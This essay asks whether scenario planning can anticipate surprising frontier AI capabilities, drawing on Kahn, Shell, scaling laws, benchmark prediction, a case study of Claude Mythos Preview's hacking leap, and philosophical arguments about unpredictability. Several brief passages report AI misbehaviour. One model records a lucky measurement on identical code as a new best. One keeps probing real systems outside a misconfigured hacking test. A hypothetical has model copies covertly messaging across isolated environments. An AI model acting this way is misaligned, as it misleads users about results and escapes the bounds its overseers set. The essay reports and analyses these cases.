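# Can scenario methods anticipate frontier AI progress that may surprise its own developers?

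## What scenario methods are and what counts as a surprise

Scenario planning is a family of methods for thinking about a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners describe several ways events could unfold and ask what they would do in each. Military strategists and oil companies adopted these methods between the 1950s and the 1970s. More recently, people who work on artificial intelligence, including the UK government, have applied them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Frontier AI is hard to plan for because the companies that build these models can forecast some broad measures of the next one and still not know what it will be able to do.

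Writers on scenarios use the basic terms loosely, so this section defines them with one example. Suppose an AI company is about to train a new model for writing software. Such models are often measured by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The company's current model has a time horizon of two working days.

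A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold. It is meant to help people prepare and need not describe the most likely future. In one scenario for this company, the new model reaches a time horizon of a working month, the company hands most of its engineering over to the model, later models arrive faster, and competitors rush to catch up. A forecast is a claim about a future event or quantity that carries a probability or that someone can score against the outcome, such as a 60% chance that some model reaches a one-month time horizon before the end of 2027. Nobody can score the scenario this way because its writers never claimed that it would happen. If they dated each step and published the whole as their best guess, it would be a forecast story, a single dated narrative that readers can grade. AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is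 an example.

A critical uncertainty is an unknown factor that matters greatly to the outcome, and planners use such factors as axes for building scenarios. In the example, it might be whether skill at work a computer can check, such as code that must pass a test, carries over to work only people can judge. If it does, the new model runs whole projects; otherwise, it writes excellent code for people who still decide what to build. Each of these is a branch, one of the courses events could take from a given point in a scenario or scenario set. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI governance, holds that neither AI experts nor forecasters predict the field reliably, and recommends scenarios partly as a way to find the right questions to forecast. Here, the question would be whether the skill carries over, which a planner who looked only at time horizons might never have asked.

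### Kahn, Shell and the workshop method

Herman Kahn, a physicist turned military strategist, developed scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, where he worked on nuclear war for the US military. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he had no real cases to study and invented hypothetical ones. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts that his book *On Thermonuclear War* contained estimates of casualties and descriptions of how ordinary people would live and rebuild after a nuclear war.

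*The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded in 1961, explains the reasoning behind this most clearly. It argues that invented case histories partly make up for a shortage of real ones. They also force the analyst to work through details that an abstract treatment would let him skip, and to notice where a critical choice could change the course of events. The text rejects scenarios as predictive devices and warns readers to expect further surprises. It also concedes that scenarios "may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on", which is a serious limitation if the worry is about things nobody has thought of.

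Kahn also made forecasts. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016) later checked some of the book's claims in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Such a check is reasonable for a list of likely inventions, but it would make little sense for a story about food rationing after a nuclear exchange.

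Shell turned to scenarios because its ordinary planning was failing. In 1965 the company introduced a computer-driven planning system that looked six years ahead. According to Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, the system was wrong about a good deal even within those six years, and executives shut it down in the early 1970s. Meanwhile, Pierre Wack, then at Shell's French company, had tried Kahn's approach. Wack (1985) recounts in *Scenarios* that his group built four scenarios from two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would liberalise its oil market. He was disappointed because combining obvious uncertainties led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions".

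His next step, the most important one for AI, was to begin separating what was uncertain from what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone can tell that the water will reach the cities downstream within days. For oil, his team compared each producing country's reserves with its government's ability to spend more oil money usefully. No country had plenty of both. The governments with the most oil to sell therefore had little reason to pump it as fast as importers wanted. Demand for imports was about to climb steeply, so there would be a shortage and a price shock whatever else happened.

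The team's scenarios of September 1972 put the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but the embargo came in the autumn of 1973. Wack estimates that at first no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. (According to the magazine strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios struggle to make real decisions with them.) Shell's response shocked Wack and changed his aim. He had wanted to produce a document that would hold up when later compared with reality, and now he wanted to change how managers saw the world.

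This is the best-known success in the field, but the main accounts call for some caution because they come from insiders. Wack headed the planning group, Wilkinson wrote scenarios at Shell, and Kupers was an executive there. Still, Wilkinson and Kupers candidly report that top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the scenario operation nearly closed at least three times.

Peter Schwartz, who ran the Shell team in the early 1980s, later spread a simpler version through a consultancy, Global Business Network. Workshop participants list the forces that bear on a decision, pick the two that are both most important and most uncertain, cross them to make a four-box grid, and write a story for each box. Schwartz and Ogilvy (1998), in *Plotting Your Scenarios*, describe the task as cutting a virtually infinite number of futures down to three or four plots. *The Current state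 of scenario development* (2007) treats the grid as the consultants' default technique and credits Wack with creating it. Wilkinson and Kupers disagree, writing that such grids were never core to Shell's practice and that people associate them with the company because Schwartz promoted them afterwards. Both claims could have arisen because Wack, by his own account, built a grid in France and then moved on from it. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a guide for workshop facilitators, calls the resulting scenarios evocative but "not too surprising". It describes them as more useful as caricatures of the present than as radical futures, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to anticipate surprises.

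### What people want from a scenario

Kahn wanted scenarios to serve as rehearsal, Wack wanted managers to give up a false assumption, and Schwartz (1992), in *Re‐perceiving the future through the lens of the past*, wanted people to recognise the signals of a surprise early enough to act on them. A forecast can fairly be judged by whether it came true, but that test suits some of these aims better than others.

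It hardly affects rehearsal. An AI company that rehearses its response to the theft of one of its models may discover that nobody on the night shift has the authority to shut down a server, which is useful to know even if no theft ever happens.

Changes in assumptions have to be checked differently, by looking at whether anyone makes different decisions afterwards. Wack's figure of one third is evidence of this kind. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, presents a recent variant that begins by making explicit the "ghost scenario", the unstated future that a company's present strategy takes for granted. It describes an exercise from early 2025 at Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, whose executives had mostly extended current trends and expected AI to disrupt employment only moderately. The strategy team built alternative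 scenarios around whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene in the labour market.

When planners use scenarios for early recognition, it matters again whether the scenarios match what happens. Planners attach indicators to each scenario so that they can tell which one is unfolding, but they can do this only for scenarios someone has written. If events take a course outside the set, planners have no indicators for it and may well mistake what they see for confirmation of the closest scenario.

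The accuracy of scenarios also mattered more at Shell than practitioners' usual disclaimer suggests. Wilkinson and Kupers write that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. Yet Wack writes of the disruption his team built into the 1973 scenarios that "we knew it would happen". If oil had stayed cheap for another twenty years, managers' new picture of the world would have been wrong. Wack's team took that possibility seriously enough to write two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared. Shell could tolerate being wrong about the date of the shock, but not about its mechanism.

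### How a frontier model gets its abilities

Unum's planners asked how AI would affect employment. A scenario about frontier AI itself has to describe what the models can do, which depends on how companies build them.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. The network receives a vast quantity of text, code and often images, and at each point it guesses the next fragment. An algorithm then shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, the network continues text very well and has gained a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and problem-solving skill, because these improve its guesses.

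Further training turns this into something people can use. Developers show the model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. Finally, staff and outside specialists test the model on standard sets of problems, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and give it long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Some of this testing happens during training, and in effect it continues after release, when users try things that no tester tried.

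The developers of a model choose its data, network size and rewards, but they don't write the procedure by which it finds a bug, as an engineer would in ordinary software. Nobody can yet reliably list a model's skills by inspecting its trained parameters. The error on the training objective is of limited help because it is an average over an enormous range of cases, and quite different mixtures of skills can produce the same average. What a trained model can do on actual tasks therefore has a separate name, downstream capability. Developers have to measure it by testing, but a test reveals only the abilities the tester thought to look for, and a failure may only mean that the instructions were poor or that the model lacked a tool.

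### Surprises of degree and of kind

A surprise of degree occurs when a quantity the scenario tracked takes an unexpected value or reaches an expected value at an unexpected time. If the planners in the software example expected a one-month time horizon in late 2027 and a model reaches it in February, that is a surprise of degree. Hudson Institute's *Danger Invites Rescue* describes two habits that lead to such surprises. Some analysts nearly always expect a trend to level off too soon, and others barely consider that it might level off at all.

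A surprise of kind is an event that no branch described. Suppose the same planners tracked time horizons carefully, but copies of the new model, running in test environments that were supposed to be separate, found a way to leave one another messages and divide up the work. If no branch covered cooperation between copies, adjusting the numbers would not have prepared the planners for it.

Whether an event is a surprise of degree or of kind depends on what the planners or forecasters wrote down, so the same event can be both. The 1973 oil embargo was a surprise of degree for Shell's planners because it came about two years earlier than they expected. Wack reprints a summary of what a panel of business people had expected of the 1970s, which lists mild recessions, inflation of nearly 4.5% a year and slower growth in profits. The summary doesn't mention oil supply, so the embargo was a surprise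 of kind relative to that summary. A remote possibility also stops being a potential surprise of kind once somebody describes it. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) urges planners to analyse events of low probability and high impact, and each one they write up becomes a branch.

Scenario writers could take credit for anticipating any surprise by including a branch that reads "the model does something unexpected". A branch should count as anticipating an event only if a reader who had prepared for that branch would have recognised the event and known which preparations applied. People who grade scenarios will still disagree about borderline cases.

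Surprise at how people and governments react to a model is different from surprise at what it can do. If the new model had exactly the time horizon that the planners described, but the government forbade its sale or the company kept it for internal use, the planners would have been right about the technology and wrong about the reaction. Most of scenario planning's record consists of predicting reactions. Kahn imagined how governments would behave in a crisis. Wack worked out countries' oil policies from their national interests, and wrote of Iran's likely change of course that in Iran's place "we would behave the same way". A planner cannot reason like this about the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. So Shell's success, even taken at face value, is only weak evidence that scenarios can anticipate capabilities.

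It may still be some evidence, since AI also has predetermined elements. Planners can use a data centre already under construction to estimate how much computing power a developer will have for training in a year or two, much as they can use rain upstream to predict a river's level. It is harder to infer what a model trained there will be able to do.

We can then use evidence to answer which claims about capabilities scenario writers can make, in how much detail, and how far ahead. "Models will get better at programming" is a safe claim for next year but almost useless. "Some model will have a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027" can be scored, but it doesn't specify which month-long jobs the model can do. "Copies of a model will pass messages between separate test environments in 2027" would be very useful to a security team if its author had grounds for writing it beforehand.

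## Sorting what developers can predict about the next model from what they cannot

Developers most directly control compute, the number of arithmetic operations they spend on training. From compute they can predict quite precisely the model's average error at the end of training. That error gives some guidance on how the model will score on standard tests, much less on whether it will have a particular ability, such as breaking into a web browser, and very little on how it will behave in use. A scenario writer who makes a claim about the next model should therefore know whether it concerns compute, average error, test scores, a particular ability or behavior in use.

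### From compute to training loss

Researchers call a model's average error in guessing the next fragment of text the loss. Over many training runs the loss falls with compute along a curve of this form:

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(-b)

C is the training compute, and L(C) is the final loss of a model trained with that much compute. L0 is the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, because no model could predict every next word of a text. The positive number a sets the size of the gap above L0, and the positive number b sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows. Developers train a series of small models, fit L0, a and b to their losses, and calculate the loss of a much larger model before training it.

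The exponent b is small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) put it at about 0.054 for a version of the law without a floor, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%, and halving the loss would take roughly 380,000 times the compute. The paper also located a point, far beyond the largest models it covered, where two of its own equations contradict each other, so the predictions must fail somewhere before that point. Where that point falls depends heavily on the exact exponents, so it gives only a rough idea of how far to trust the curve.

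OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration when it trained GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted the curve to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results. The prediction was very close to GPT-4's final loss on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. This worked because OpenAI trained the small models in the same way as the large one. A developer that changes its data or method has to fit the curve again.

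### Steady loss and sudden abilities

In 2022 researchers began to argue about whether models' abilities improve as smoothly as their loss falls. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a large model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that it could not have been extrapolated from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps can come from how researchers score the answers, because steady improvement can look sudden when only a perfect answer earns credit.

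Suppose a model must get 20 steps right to solve a problem, and it gets each step right independently with probability p. It then solves the whole problem with probability p^20, which is 12% at p = 0.90, 36% at 0.95, and 82% at 0.99. Someone who scored only whole answers would see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding, although its accuracy on individual steps had risen by only nine points.

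Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a developer who measured a model's performance on each step could have predicted the jump. The jump is still real for people who use the model, because they need the whole answer. Developers also have to know what the steps are before they can measure them, which is easy for a school arithmetic problem but hard for a task that nobody has seen a machine attempt. The formula also fails once a model can notice and correct its own mistakes.

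The choice of metric does not explain every jump. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites work that attributes some apparent emergence to thresholds in the metric, and other work suggesting that some is a true break that occurs when the loss passes a particular value.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) offers an explanation of how the loss could fall smoothly even if a network acquired its skills one at a time. Rank the skills by how often they help with guessing the next fragment, and let the k-th skill matter for a share p_k of all guesses, with p_k proportional to 1/k^(α+1) for some positive number α. The network learns the most useful skills first. Its loss is l on guesses for which it has the relevant skill and a higher value, h, on the others. Once it has learned n skills,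 its average loss is

L(n) = l + (h − l)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

and the sum in brackets shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(-α), which is a power law like the one for compute. If α is 1, learning the 101st skill lowers the average by only about 0.006% of the gap between h and l. A developer who watched the loss would not notice it, whether the skill concerned Welsh verse or computer viruses. This is a hypothesis about how networks learn, and real skills may overlap or arrive gradually. It is still enough to show that a smooth loss curve is no evidence that abilities will arrive smoothly.

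### From loss to benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of problems with a scoring rule. OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes noticeably when a pass rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, even though an ordinary average would barely move. This method deals with part of the metric problem, but it works only if the smaller models solve a problem at least occasionally. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the one group whose results OpenAI published and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

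If no small model solves a problem, this method has nothing to extrapolate. It can also mislead when there is a clear trend. The Hindsight Neglect test checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Models had been getting worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

Outsiders had less information. Before GPT-4's release, one forecaster estimated its loss and used that estimate to predict a score of 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4%.

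Several recent papers dispute benchmark prediction's reputation for being unreliable. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, predict the score directly from compute, because methods that first predict the loss and then convert it into a score add up the errors of both steps. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy corrected for lucky guesses, C is compute, and A and α are numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the histories of public models and used it to extend the performance curves. They abandoned a fixed formula because performance improves with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others.

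Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated roughly the best score that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after all later training. They set the estimate so that 98% of models should score at or below it, then checked how many of the next period's models did.

| Work | Models and tests | Reach of the prediction | Error |
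|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Smaller models trained like GPT-4; HumanEval without its 15 hardest problems | Up to 1,000 times the compute | Small on most problems; too optimistic on the easiest |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 130 training runs, up to 17 billion parameters; 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average; 5.6 on school mathematics |
| Hu and colleagues | Public model checkpoints; 66 tasks | Model families not used in fitting | 1.99% on average, against 3.56% for logistic curves |
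| Zhang and colleagues | About 7,000 checkpoints in all; six benchmarks | The next three months, within the range of compute already seen | On four benchmarks, the share under the line stayed within 2 points of 98% |

These errors are small enough for the predictions to be useful, but the tests were fairly easy. Krajewski's largest model had 17 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model, and the predictions spanned less than a factor of ten in compute. Zhang and colleagues looked only one quarter ahead and avoided extrapolating to larger budgets. All the papers predict scores on benchmarks that already exist. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds the condition that the mix of training data stays the same, but frontier developers change their data constantly. When the mix is fixed, models with equal loss have similar abilities even if their architectures differ, although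 the curve that links loss to ability varies greatly between tasks and sometimes reverses direction.

Reinforcement learning weakens the link further. Zhang and colleagues compared models fresh from pretraining with the best that later training achieved at the same compute. The gap was small on tests of knowledge but large on hard mathematics and following instructions. In mathematics, the best attainable score also kept rising from one period to the next without extra pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning works well where a computer can easily check the result, so the next model's strengths depend partly on which checkable tasks its developer chose to train it on. Outsiders usually don't know which tasks those are, so an employee may expect a jump that surprises everyone else. Even the employee may not know how much training on one task will improve performance on another.

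### Trends over time and where the measurements run out

Most planners don't know how much compute the next model will use, let alone what tasks it will be trained on, so they extrapolate benchmark scores over time. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers on a single scale. This makes it possible to score a model that has results on only some of the benchmarks.

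In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Extending that rate from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167. This wasn't a true forecast, because Epoch calculated the rate partly from models released after GPT-5. Still, a planner who had extended the line would have come close to the actual score.

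One company's models can depart from their own trend while the field as a whole stays on its trend. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with many private benchmarks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, reports that Anthropic's recent rate of progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the break in the trend is placed. The range is so wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3* (2026), relays Ramez Naam's argument that the field had not accelerated, because Claude models had long scored below OpenAI's and were now only narrowly ahead. Mowshowitz still counts the result as a break in Claude's trend. Both readings fit the same scores, so whether the model counts as a surprise depends on whether a planner compares it with Claude's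 trend or the field's.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the time horizon at 50% success had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Later estimates by others put the doubling time near four months. A dated scenario depends heavily on which rate it uses. Starting from the 320 minutes that METR's table gave Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon a year later would be about 19 hours at the slowest rate, 43 hours with a doubling every four months, and 92 hours at the fastest. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

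None of those three projections is currently easy to check. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The software company in the earlier example was waiting for a horizon of one working month, about 160 hours. If the next model reached that, METR's current tests could not confirm it. The forecast would still be clear, but nobody could score it until someone had built longer tasks and timed skilled people doing them.

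The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run into a similar limit with hacking. In May 2026 it reported that two models of that year had exceeded its trend for cyber tasks. Its tests include simulated company networks with no defenders on duty and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warns that networks without defences will soon be so easy that they can't be used to tell the strongest models apart or assess trends. The tests may therefore fail to capture the surprises of degree that planners most need to measure.

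### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it generally, largely because of its skill at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could, when asked, find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the software should forbid. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times.

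According to the system card, early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour safety review before it opened an early version of the model to staff on 24 February. The card describes the leap in hacking as something the model demonstrated in testing. A month before the announcement, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. On this account, Anthropic had a fair idea of the model's general strength before it knew about the hacking ability that decided how it released the model.

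Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for these skills, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic had for the first time given the model serious reinforcement learning on attacks. Hacking suits that kind of training very well because there is plenty of open software to practise on, and a computer can check whether an attack worked much more easily than it can devise one. The model also improved most in hacking, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas, which is the pattern targeted practice would produce. But this explanation is inferred from the scores, without inside information, and strong general coding skill could produce much the same pattern.

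Anthropic's denial deserves more weight because it comes from people who know how they trained the model. But it is narrow, since the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training tasks that exercised the relevant skills under another name. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the list of tasks. If the rival explanation is right, Anthropic should have expected some improvement in hacking, and outsiders could have guessed this by asking which valuable skills are easy to check. If Anthropic is right, the skill was a side effect of other progress and would not have appeared even on a complete list of training tasks.

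Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the size of the leap but leaves the question of training open. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. These figures mostly concern exploit writing.

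Epoch found less evidence of a leap in discovering flaws, so a prediction of "a leap in hacking" would have been half right. In May, 21 organisations recorded well over three times as many serious flaws as the 2025 baseline, but they had also started spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview found just one minor new flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

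Mowshowitz quotes another blogger, Scott Alexander, who argues that even the leap is partly an effect of measurement, and that hacking scores had been climbing steadily for eighteen months. If a model gains one IQ point a year and every task on a test requires an IQ of 120, its score will go from 0% to 100% in the year it reaches 120. AISI's results illustrate the point. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. That gain is moderate, but Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

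Mowshowitz replies that the threshold is sometimes what matters. An attacker who gets two-thirds of the way through a network may gain nothing. He adds that the underlying ability also grew by an unusually large amount, because Anthropic had learned to use a larger model well. The two arguments are compatible. Steady progress towards a threshold is predictable in principle, but planners need to know where the threshold lies. Before April 2026, few people could have said what average number of steps would be enough for a complete attack.

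This advance surprised Anthropic in degree rather than in kind. Its researchers had regularly graded models on a five-level scale of how badly they could break open-source programs, with complete control of the program as the top level. Opus 4.6 had reached the third level once in about 7,000 runs, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten programs. Anthropic had described the top level before any of its models reached it, but had not expected one to do so when it did. Mowshowitz also thinks the timing surprised people at Anthropic, though that is his impression and not a statement by the company. He had expected something of the sort fairly soon.

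Others had no such ladder. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. A software company whose plans assumed that only scarce specialists could write such exploits had no scenario branch for this, so it faced a surprise of kind. Its planners could have written that branch a year earlier from public information. The date would have been wrong by some months, but a reader who had prepared for the branch would have known in April to start patching faster.

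Anthropic's later statements suggest how its expectations had gone wrong. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Two harder ones appeared within weeks, one of which consists of 41 flaws in a browser component. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of those cases, and no other model tested under the same conditions did so in any.

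Another example is an earlier test in which models steal simulated money by exploiting smart contracts, programs that hold funds on a blockchain. The total stolen by the best models had been doubling every 1.1 months, and the company expected this to level off eventually. It has since been doubling every 0.7 months. The company's forecast hasn't strictly been proved wrong because it gave no date, which is a good reason for scenario writers to include dates in theirs.

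### Behaviour in use

Developers can misjudge a model even after they have started using it. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Staff also reported that the model made them about four times as productive on average, though their answers varied widely, while the company estimated that research as a whole had sped up by less than a factor of two. Scenario writers who say a model "does the work of a research team" therefore have to specify whether they mean the productivity of individual staff or the overall speed of research.

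Models with high scores can also behave oddly. A user asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After it had made the real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best, even though it had noted in its own records that the code was the same. No benchmark for programming skill would have led anyone to expect this. Developers find out about such behaviour mainly by reading what the model did.

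A model's behaviour also depends on its environment. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had come into contact with real computer systems during hacking exercises because someone had misconfigured the tests and left a route to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had known about the mistake. Claude was looking for the hidden item that counts as success in such exercises, and it kept looking outside the test. Anthropic thinks the model might have acted differently if it had been told in its instructions that it had internet access. The company had measured Claude's hacking skill many times by then, but to predict this event it would also have needed to know about the misconfiguration.

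## Whether inventions can be foreseen at all

Developers would have caught some of these surprises with harder tests, and another by checking the network settings. But some philosophers have argued that nobody can predict new knowledge even in principle, which would remain an obstacle however well developers measured their models. AI progress depends on new knowledge, so this argument casts doubt on any scenario that describes an invention nobody has made yet.

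### Popper's argument

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave the best-known version in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories, such as Marx's, that claim to find laws or patterns in history and to predict its course from them. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, follows Popper's own summary, which has five steps:

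1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can work in the way theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore theories like Marx's have the wrong aim.

Few people dispute that knowledge shapes history, and McDonough gives antibiotics as an example. He uses Thomas Malthus to show how unpredictable knowledge makes history unpredictable. Malthus expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation, but he reasoned from the science of his day and could not know what people would later learn about growing food.

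That inference is too hasty, because many forecasts depend much less on future discoveries than Malthus's, which failed because it depended directly on farming methods. Popper himself conceded that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, adds that people in the future will keep much of today's knowledge, so we already know part of what they will know. This leaves room for AI forecasts that are conditional on methods staying roughly as they are. If someone then finds a much better method, the condition no longer holds, but the reasoning may still have been sound.

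Popper's shortest argument that the growth of knowledge can't be predicted is that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". The word "only" makes this true by definition, so it doesn't help a forecaster tell which facts will stay unknown until tomorrow. Popper also claimed to have a formal proof. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof is that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results. Popper extended this to whole societies, but one member of a society can still know what the others have yet to find out. For example, a company that has secretly discovered a better training method can reasonably expect its rivals to discover it too.

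It is reasonable to expect that some inventions can be foreseen, because different people often make the same invention at about the same time. *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010) gives the example of Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray, who both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876. Someone who had seen both men's work the year before could have predicted a telephone. But they would have needed access to two nearly finished inventions, so the example mostly supports short-range predictions by insiders.

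### The wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to include "the present elaboration of the very concept". In his example, as recounted in The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, anyone who tried to predict the wheel would have had to explain what a wheel was, and so would have invented it.

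MacIntyre also argued, in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), that social science cannot produce scientific explanations, because its subject matter lacks the necessary kind of predictability. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this view, which would mean that there could never be any social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, largely agreed with MacIntyre but argued that many human events are unpredictable because people's understanding of themselves helps to make those events what they are. This is a serious difficulty for predicting whether governments will come to see themselves as competitors in an AI race, but it has little bearing on predicting what a model can do.

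*Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023), an essay from the University of Turku, describes an argument related to the wheel argument but about evidence rather than concepts. If a theory implies some fact that we don't yet believe, we don't have enough reason to believe the theory either. Once scientists discover the fact, it may give us reason to believe the theory, but by then it is too late to predict the discovery.

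This argument treats belief as all or nothing. A researcher who has just thought of a new training method may consider it 30% likely to work. She doesn't believe that it will work, but she has still made a forecast. She can do this because she can already describe the method and lacks only the result.

The Turku essay itself replies that people can say useful things about research without knowing what it will find. Physicists who run expensive fusion experiments can't predict whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but they have good reason to think the experiments will help them find out. An AI developer is often in the same position before a large training run. The essay also points out that the arguments assume future science will change radically, which nobody can be sure of in advance.

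Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, accepts more of the pessimists' case. He notes that the ancients could not have known many facts about a sword because they had no concept of carbon or electrical conduction. He still sees no inherent problem in predicting that a discovery will occur, as long as the forecaster doesn't describe it in detail. More detail always makes a claim less secure. We may estimate that a tree is about 25 feet tall, feel quite sure that it is between 20 and 30, and be absolutely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Similarly, "some company will find a much cheaper way to train models by 2028" is safer than a forecast that also names the part of training that will become cheaper. The wheel argument applies only when the forecaster tries to explain the new method.

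### Predicting what a machine will do without knowing how

A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by describing what an invention will do but not how it will work. Mises Wire gives the example of television, which people foresaw before they could build it.

In 1968 David Levy, a chess master, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978. According to *Chess and Informatics*, Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 points to 1.5. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. All three men could understand and settle the bet without knowing how a winning machine would work. McCarthy and Newell were right that computers would become very strong at chess, but they expected it too soon.

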